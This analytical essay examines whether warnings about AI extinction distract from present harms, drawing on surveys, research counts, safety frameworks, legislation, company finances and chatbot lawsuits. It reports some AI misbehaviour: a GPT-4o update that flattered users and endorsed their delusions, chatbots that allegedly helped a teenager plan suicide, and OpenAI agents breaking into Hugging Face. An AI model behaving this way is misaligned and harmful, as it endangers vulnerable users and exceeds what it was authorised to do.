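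Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the article's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treat the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention. No other team appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal.

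Longer exposure may have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Respondents had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The survey covered only existential risk, so it can't show whether anyone became less concerned about present harms such as wrongful arrests.

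Warnings of extinction are not very effective at moving the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. In a larger British trial by Social Change Lab, 3,467 adults read about various harms, and extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The post adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026.

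These results make it hard to argue that the warnings dominate public attention. Officials could still be distracted by them, and may spend months on a danger that few voters would protest about.

News coverage also focused mostly on present harms, at least until late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries about the negative effects of AI. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% covered existential risks.

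The model put about 15% of a test sample in a plainly wrong category. That is a high error rate, but it is unlikely to reverse a sevenfold difference. A bigger worry is that Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so some leading newspapers may be under-represented. Their sample also ends in October 2024, two years before the resignations and calls for a slowdown that brought extinction back into the news.

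*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that reporters concentrate on tangible social harms more than academic papers do. If attention favours future risks anywhere, it is therefore more likely to do so in research than in the press.

### What AI companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. Strauss and colleagues accuse the companies of severely neglecting the risks of AI in everyday use. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors.

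The universities' figure was only 6%. Both percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, with credit for joint work divided among the institutions: 67 of 1,527 for the companies and 217 of 3,578 for the universities. If the companies had matched the academic rate, they would have published about 93 such papers in just over five years, 26 more than they did. Commercial motives can't fully explain why such papers are scarce, because universities have no chatbot to protect and also publish few of them.

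Strauss and colleagues partly answer this. The companies hold the records of what users asked, how the models replied and what went wrong, while outside researchers have to rely on incidents reported in the press and a few old collections of chats. Academics may have published little because they lacked data. The companies had the data, which makes their 4% look worse than the comparison suggests.

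Relative to their output, the companies published about twice as much as the universities on hallucinations and other factual errors, which annoy paying customers, but only about a third as much on misinformation, which mostly hurts other people. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk for the companies' priorities. The choice of topics fits the commercial explanation better, because a researcher preoccupied with extinction would have little reason to study hallucinations rather than misinformation.

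Some gaps in the research are serious whatever their cause. Six corporate papers and 16 academic ones covered persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, but none dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot, which users' families have since raised in lawsuits.

The 4% figure is rough because Strauss and colleagues found the papers by searching for words such as "clinician", "financial" and "phishing", so a paper on forecasting share prices could count as work on a high-risk area. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety or reliability. The search had no terms for war or policing, so the study can't show whether companies neglect the harms that armed forces and immigration agencies cause with AI.

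Papers are also a poor guide to what a company does about its own products. The count left out system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, and it could not include unpublished work. Developers filter requests, close accounts and retrain models after complaints. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. An engineer might spend a year improving how a chatbot responds to suicidal users and never write a paper about it.

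Defenders can therefore argue that the 4% figure greatly understates the companies' effort on present harms. But outsiders can't tell how large the unpublished effort is or whether it works, and smaller companies can't copy unpublished safeguards. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, two of the most common protections in use.

Neglect of present harms can also have causes unrelated to concern about extinction. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared recorded incidents with the risks listed in model cards, the descriptions that people publish with a model. Malicious use accounted for more than 22% of the recorded harms and 17% of the risks that academic researchers identified, but only 4% of the risks in the cards. Worry about superintelligence seems unlikely to explain why the cards so rarely list malicious uses such as fraud.

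### The growth of safety research

Across the field, research on safety has grown much faster than research on ethics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of the year's papers to 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%.

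Ethics research kept growing even as safety research overtook it. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, while the conferences as a whole grew about threefold. Ethics research might have grown even faster if safety had attracted less money and fewer students, but a count of papers can't show whether it would have.

Very little of the new work was about catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming or alignment training. Only 28 papers in six years, about one in 2,500 of all the papers, dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. There is more such research than this count shows, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, and many people study interpretability because they fear losing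 control of AI. Still, much of this work is also useful to a company that only wants its chatbot to follow instructions.

Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro classed a paper as ethics only if it studied harm that AI causes to people and groups. They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and usually classed work on social bias in language models as ethics. They did not count a general reference to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as a mention of social harm, so a paper on stopping a model from helping a terrorist might not count as mentioning social harm.

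Silva and Oduro put 690 papers on stereotyping and social bias in the ethics category. To estimate roughly how much that choice could matter, suppose that all 690 mention social harm and that another researcher counted them as safety papers instead.

- Safety: (246 + 690) ÷ (2,182 + 690) = 33%
- Ethics: (3,286 − 690) ÷ (4,226 − 690) = 73%

The gap would shrink from about 67 percentage points to 41. So the definitions matter a great deal, but a large difference would probably remain.

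Silva and Oduro knew that their categories partly determined the result, so they also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm, regardless of the paper's category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Several of the others, which were about ethics, had found that toxicity filters or alignment training, though meant to make models safer, were causing present harm to racialised users, especially speakers of African American English.

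This is good evidence that safety research defines harm narrowly. Silva and Oduro also argue that the AI safety movement has used money and political influence to turn governments' attention away from present harms, but their data are about conference papers and can't show that.

Fewer than 5% of the ethics papers and fewer than 1% of the safety papers drew on deployed systems. A city that wanted to know whether its police force's face-matching software was reliable would find relatively little help in either group of papers.

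Specialists do not agree on which risks should come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for the period to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

### What frontier safety frameworks leave out

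The developers' own rules cover a much narrower range of risks than the experts are concerned about. According to Silva and Oduro, frontier safety frameworks focus on the same three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. Most contain nothing that triggers action when a model discriminates, for example by performing much worse for Black users in housing or employment.

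Nvidia and Cohere are the two exceptions. Nvidia includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

The narrower scope is defensible because a capability threshold suits a danger that appears when a model learns to do something new, such as guiding a novice through producing a virus. Discrimination has no comparable starting point, since even a very weak model can mark down women's job applications, and the damage depends mostly on how an employer uses it. Usage policies, product tests and anti-discrimination law may be better tools against discrimination.

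But a framework is where a developer commits to delaying a model. If a fault lies outside the framework, managers may still decide to wait, but they have not promised to. Nvidia's clause also shows that a company can include discrimination as a trigger if it wants to.

The same omission affects military use. A model could satisfy a framework limited to those three dangers and still be too inaccurate to be used to propose targets. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about borrowed safety vocabulary.

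### Laws on catastrophic risk and laws on present harms

In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. California's law, SB 53, requires them to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December.

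Laws on present harms came first. States had enacted more than 131 AI-related laws by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, published in March 2025, found that none of the states' laws addressed AI's existential threat. Nothing suggests that legislators repealed other protections when they later addressed catastrophic risk.

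California passed laws on both present and future risks in the same session. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. He also vetoed a bill to restrict employers' use of automated decisions. The veto may have left workers less protected, but he said he objected to the bill because it would burden businesses too broadly, and did not cite the risk of extinction.

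The AI committees that advised state legislators, if anything, neglected future risks such as extinction. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed committee reports from 18 states. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports, and half discussed systems that work less well for some groups than for others. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did.

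The reports did have a different bias, discussing the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks and mentioning no risks at all in agriculture. Industry was often the best-represented group. Of 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) concludes that the emphasis on AI's potential benefits in the US Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 sidelined harms such as automated scams against older people. Ten of the 16 participants represented industry, and senators often repeated their hopeful predictions without the qualifications. Critics may be right that legislators have been distracted, but in these hearings hopes for AI seem to have distracted them more than fears about it.

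Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of displacement in the laws and orders of 2023 and 2024. Europe's more recent record is harder to interpret. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Nudification is among the most concrete present harms, and the EU legislated against it while warnings of extinction were widely reported.

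However, the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed other protections. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. These duties cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, have applied since August 2025.

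A critic could fairly point out that a developer in Europe already has to consider whether its model might cause a large-scale disaster, while a job applicant must wait until at least December 2027 for some protections against a biased hiring program. But the European Commission proposed delaying these protections to reduce the burden on businesses and because technical standards were not ready, which is evidence of commercial pressure and slow preparation. The delay would support the argument that worry about catastrophe distracts from present harms only if that worry had caused it, and there is no sign that it did.

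Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the Trump administration had backed. The moratorium would have endangered rules on frontier models as well as rules on discrimination and chatbots, so people who wanted either kind had a reason to oppose it together.

Comparing the number of laws is of limited use, because a law that makes a developer publish a document is much weaker than one that lets an injured person sue. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and leaves out some of the harms at issue in this debate. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An air strike could therefore fall outside the definition however many people it killed. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military,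 defence or national security purposes.

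## How commercial pressure has affected safety commitments and products

California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but lets the developer change that framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company that needs money or fears a rival can therefore legally weaken its promises, and several developers loosened theirs in 2025 and 2026. Knowing where these developers get their money helps in judging whether money was the reason.

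### How much the Pentagon pays

Anthropic's two-year agreement of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, or an average of $100 million a year. The table compares that annual sum with each developer's revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $35.3 billion in the year to September 2026 | 0.28% |
| OpenAI | More than $40 billion a year, at the pace of August 2026 | Under 0.25% |
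| Google's parent, Alphabet | About $403 billion in 2025 | 0.02% |
| xAI | About $430 million a year, at the pace of autumn 2025 | 23% |

Anthropic's total is calculated from a figure by Sacra, an investment research site, which says customers who spent at least $100,000 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. OpenAI's comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). xAI's is projected from the $107 million that Bloomberg reported for the third quarter of 2025, before the company became part of the much larger SpaceX.

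Except at xAI, the direct income from the contracts is too small to explain much. The income mattered more to Anthropic when the company signed its contract. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 as $1.38 billion, so one quarter's share of the contract could have been 1.8% of that quarter's revenue. Even then, access to classified networks and the prospect of later contracts were probably worth more than the payments.

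The government's goodwill matters more to AI developers than its contracts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Fortune (2026) reported that investors now had to consider that the government was willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. A developer that wants to avoid such an order has a reason to please the Pentagon even without a contract.

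Anthropic kept growing after it defied the Pentagon. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute broke out, to $17.0 billion in the third. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and it warned investors that the dispute could still cause "significant reputational harm" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The cost of computing creates heavier pressure. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That averages about $45 billion a year, more than the company earned in its latest twelve months. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. A company with costs this high can afford to turn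 down a defence contract, but it can't easily stop training and selling new models.

Anthropic has some protection from its investors. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November for its sale of shares to the public, explains that the law requires the company to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders will therefore find it hard to blame shareholders if Anthropic weakens a promise, though they could still blame competitors, as they have before.

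### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework, adding that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, saying it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave.

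Google DeepMind had made a similar change two months earlier. Its revised framework said that adopting some safeguards might depend on whether other developers did the same, because these safeguards would do little for society if only one company used them.

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not help anyone. The change came in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, but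 it concerned training, and no public evidence connects the two.

In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, some with outside review. This is an improvement, since the old pause would have depended on the company's own judgement that its safeguards had fallen behind. But a report can't stop a dangerous model, and the company gave up its strongest promise at about the time keeping it might have become expensive.

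All three companies reason that one careful developer achieves little if another is careless. This is often true for misuse, because once a rival has dropped its safeguard, a would-be poisoner refused by one company's chatbot can try the rival's.

The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each company's model adds a separate danger. Suppose that a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing control of a model without strong safeguards, and a 0.1% chance with them. If one of two companies drops its safeguards, the chance that at least one loses control is about 1.1%. If the other follows, it rises to about 2%. The second company could therefore prevent nearly half of the total risk by keeping its safeguards, even after its rival had dropped its own. A framework could let a company relax its rules on misuse when a rival does, but never its rules on control.

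### What METR found about Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's policy still contains thresholds. Anthropic reaches one of them when AI helps double the pace at which the company's models improve, compared with progress made without much help from AI. The danger is that AI might help build new models faster than anyone can check them.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that the evaluator METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

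So the public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but hid how close that guess was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

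From August to October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements and interviews with researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, an estimate it described as a subjective judgement.

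Anthropic then changed its position in documents written for investors. On 2 November it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met it, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits, which may be why the prospectus was more up to date than the safety pages. Commercial pressure may therefore have made Anthropic more candid in this case.

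Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, improve security, and test its models' alignment more systematically.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be sincere, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to any rival and dangerous if a careless one used it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which concern decided a particular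 redaction.

Anthropic has had other trouble with its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to publish a corrected version. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the company's disclosure that month that a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. These failures are public because Anthropic reported the gap itself and gave METR unusual access, so a developer that published less would look better even with the same failures.

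Comparative grades reduce this problem a little. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The institute campaigns about the danger of losing that control, so its weighting of the subjects is open to dispute, but the companies that disclose and promise more ranked higher.

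The prospectus also bears on the claim that companies use talk of catastrophe to attract investors. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and calls the list of risks perhaps the wildest that any company going public has published. Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, complained that Anthropic mentioned the subject only briefly in the same filing and played down the danger. If warnings of extinction were mainly a sales pitch, a prospectus would be the obvious place to emphasise them, but Anthropic seems to have tried to sound as much like an ordinary company as it could.

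### Money from the Gulf states

Anthropic was once choosier about its investors than its rivals. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, the company ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer, CNBC reported in 2024. In July 2025, WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would now seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

He disliked taking the investment and admitted that it would probably enrich "dictators", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. He argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would struggle to keep up with the leading developers without it. He still opposed building large AI data centres there, because a government can seize or misuse a data centre on its territory, while owning shares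 would give it only a financial return.

That distinction is sound, but Amodei conceded that investors can gain soft power over a company that hopes they will invest again. The memo is also the clearest evidence that commercial need changed one of Anthropic's rules, because Amodei gave that need as the reason for the change. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, joined the next one in February 2026.

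OpenAI had fewer reservations about doing business with Gulf states. MGX invested in it in 2024 and helped to finance Stargate, its American data centre project. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Both companies justify their military work as a defence of democracy, so sharing the profits with autocracies is awkward for them.

### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

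Employees can see more of these decisions than investors or evaluators can. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. His estimate supports Coxon's fear but doesn't settle whether Anthropic should continue its work.

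David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

Robinson's criticism is the better evidence of commercial pressure, since he knew how the company turned test results into public statements. But calling a culture "broken" doesn't identify a test that managers skipped or a result they hid, and OpenAI could point to a pause it had announced in August. Neither departure proves that money outweighed safety in a particular decision. The best evidence of that comes from consumer products, where lawsuits and OpenAI's own admissions have revealed how it decided what to release.

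### Chatbots and users in distress

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him with his plans. They also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch it before Google presented its own products.

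The allegation about testing followed a July 2024 report in The Washington Post that OpenAI's staff felt pressure to finish tests for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet GPT-4o's launch date. The Post also reported that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful. If the report is right, the deadline reduced the time for testing for future dangers, and the Raines claim that it also reduced the time for protecting users. If both are right, the product launch, rather than concern about extinction, took that time away.

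OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. On the day the parents sued, however, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, which people who confide in a chatbot for months are the most likely to have.

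In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it so eager to please that it endorsed users' delusions and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had gone wrong. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call, which is its clearest admission about a release decision. The New York Times later reported that the trial had also shown that people were more likely to come back to this version. OpenAI had no formal test for flattery at the time, so it had figures favouring growth but only testers' impressions to weigh against them.

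A Florida case showed that such decisions can have legal consequences. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects, and declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

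Both chatbot companies changed their products after the lawsuits. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and began developing a way to estimate users' ages. In October it retrained its model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It reported that the model behaved as intended 91% of the time in a test of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77%.

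OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The 9% failure rate came from a test on conversations the company chose for being unusually hard, so it doesn't apply to all of them. But even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would affect 1,200 people a week.

These changes show that OpenAI could improve its treatment of users in distress when it made the problem a priority, which it did after a death, a lawsuit and much publicity. This fits the critics' complaint that developers neglect present harms, but the rush to launch and the pursuit of regular users explain the neglect better than any preoccupation with the far future.

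### Releases delayed and calls for a slower pace

Developers sometimes give up money for safety. Google withdrew from the drone contest after an ethics review, and Anthropic lost its classified work over two limits. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests showed significant progress in hacking and in writing software by itself. According to the newsletter's headline, the model had crossed the "critical" threshold, above which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development.

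Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and it delayed a release for a safety review, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026) reports. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face. The pause is evidence that a threshold can affect a company's plans even while it is racing competitors, but the broader slowdown came only after the kind of accident a framework is supposed to prevent. It was also short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September.

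In September Amodei called for a slowdown that would bind everyone, and the heads of other leading developers, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, backed him. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

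PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that Anthropic filed to go public only weeks after Amodei's essay, and the timing invites suspicion. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down on its own. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which is the process Amodei wants to slow.

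A company can sincerely want a rule that it won't follow unless its competitors do too. A factory owner may support a clean-water law and still think that cleaning up before her competitors would bankrupt her. But her support costs her little until the law passes, so it is weaker evidence of her priorities than refusing a contract or delaying a launch would be.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit, because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If the assessments and tests cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.14% of its revenue on them, while a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10%. A slower race would also give the leading companies more time to earn back what they have spent on computing.

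However, the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly burden the leading developers, because only they have much stronger models to hold back, and competitors could use the time to catch up. Legislators could further reduce incumbents' advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models and funding the tests with a levy on revenue.

In September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.
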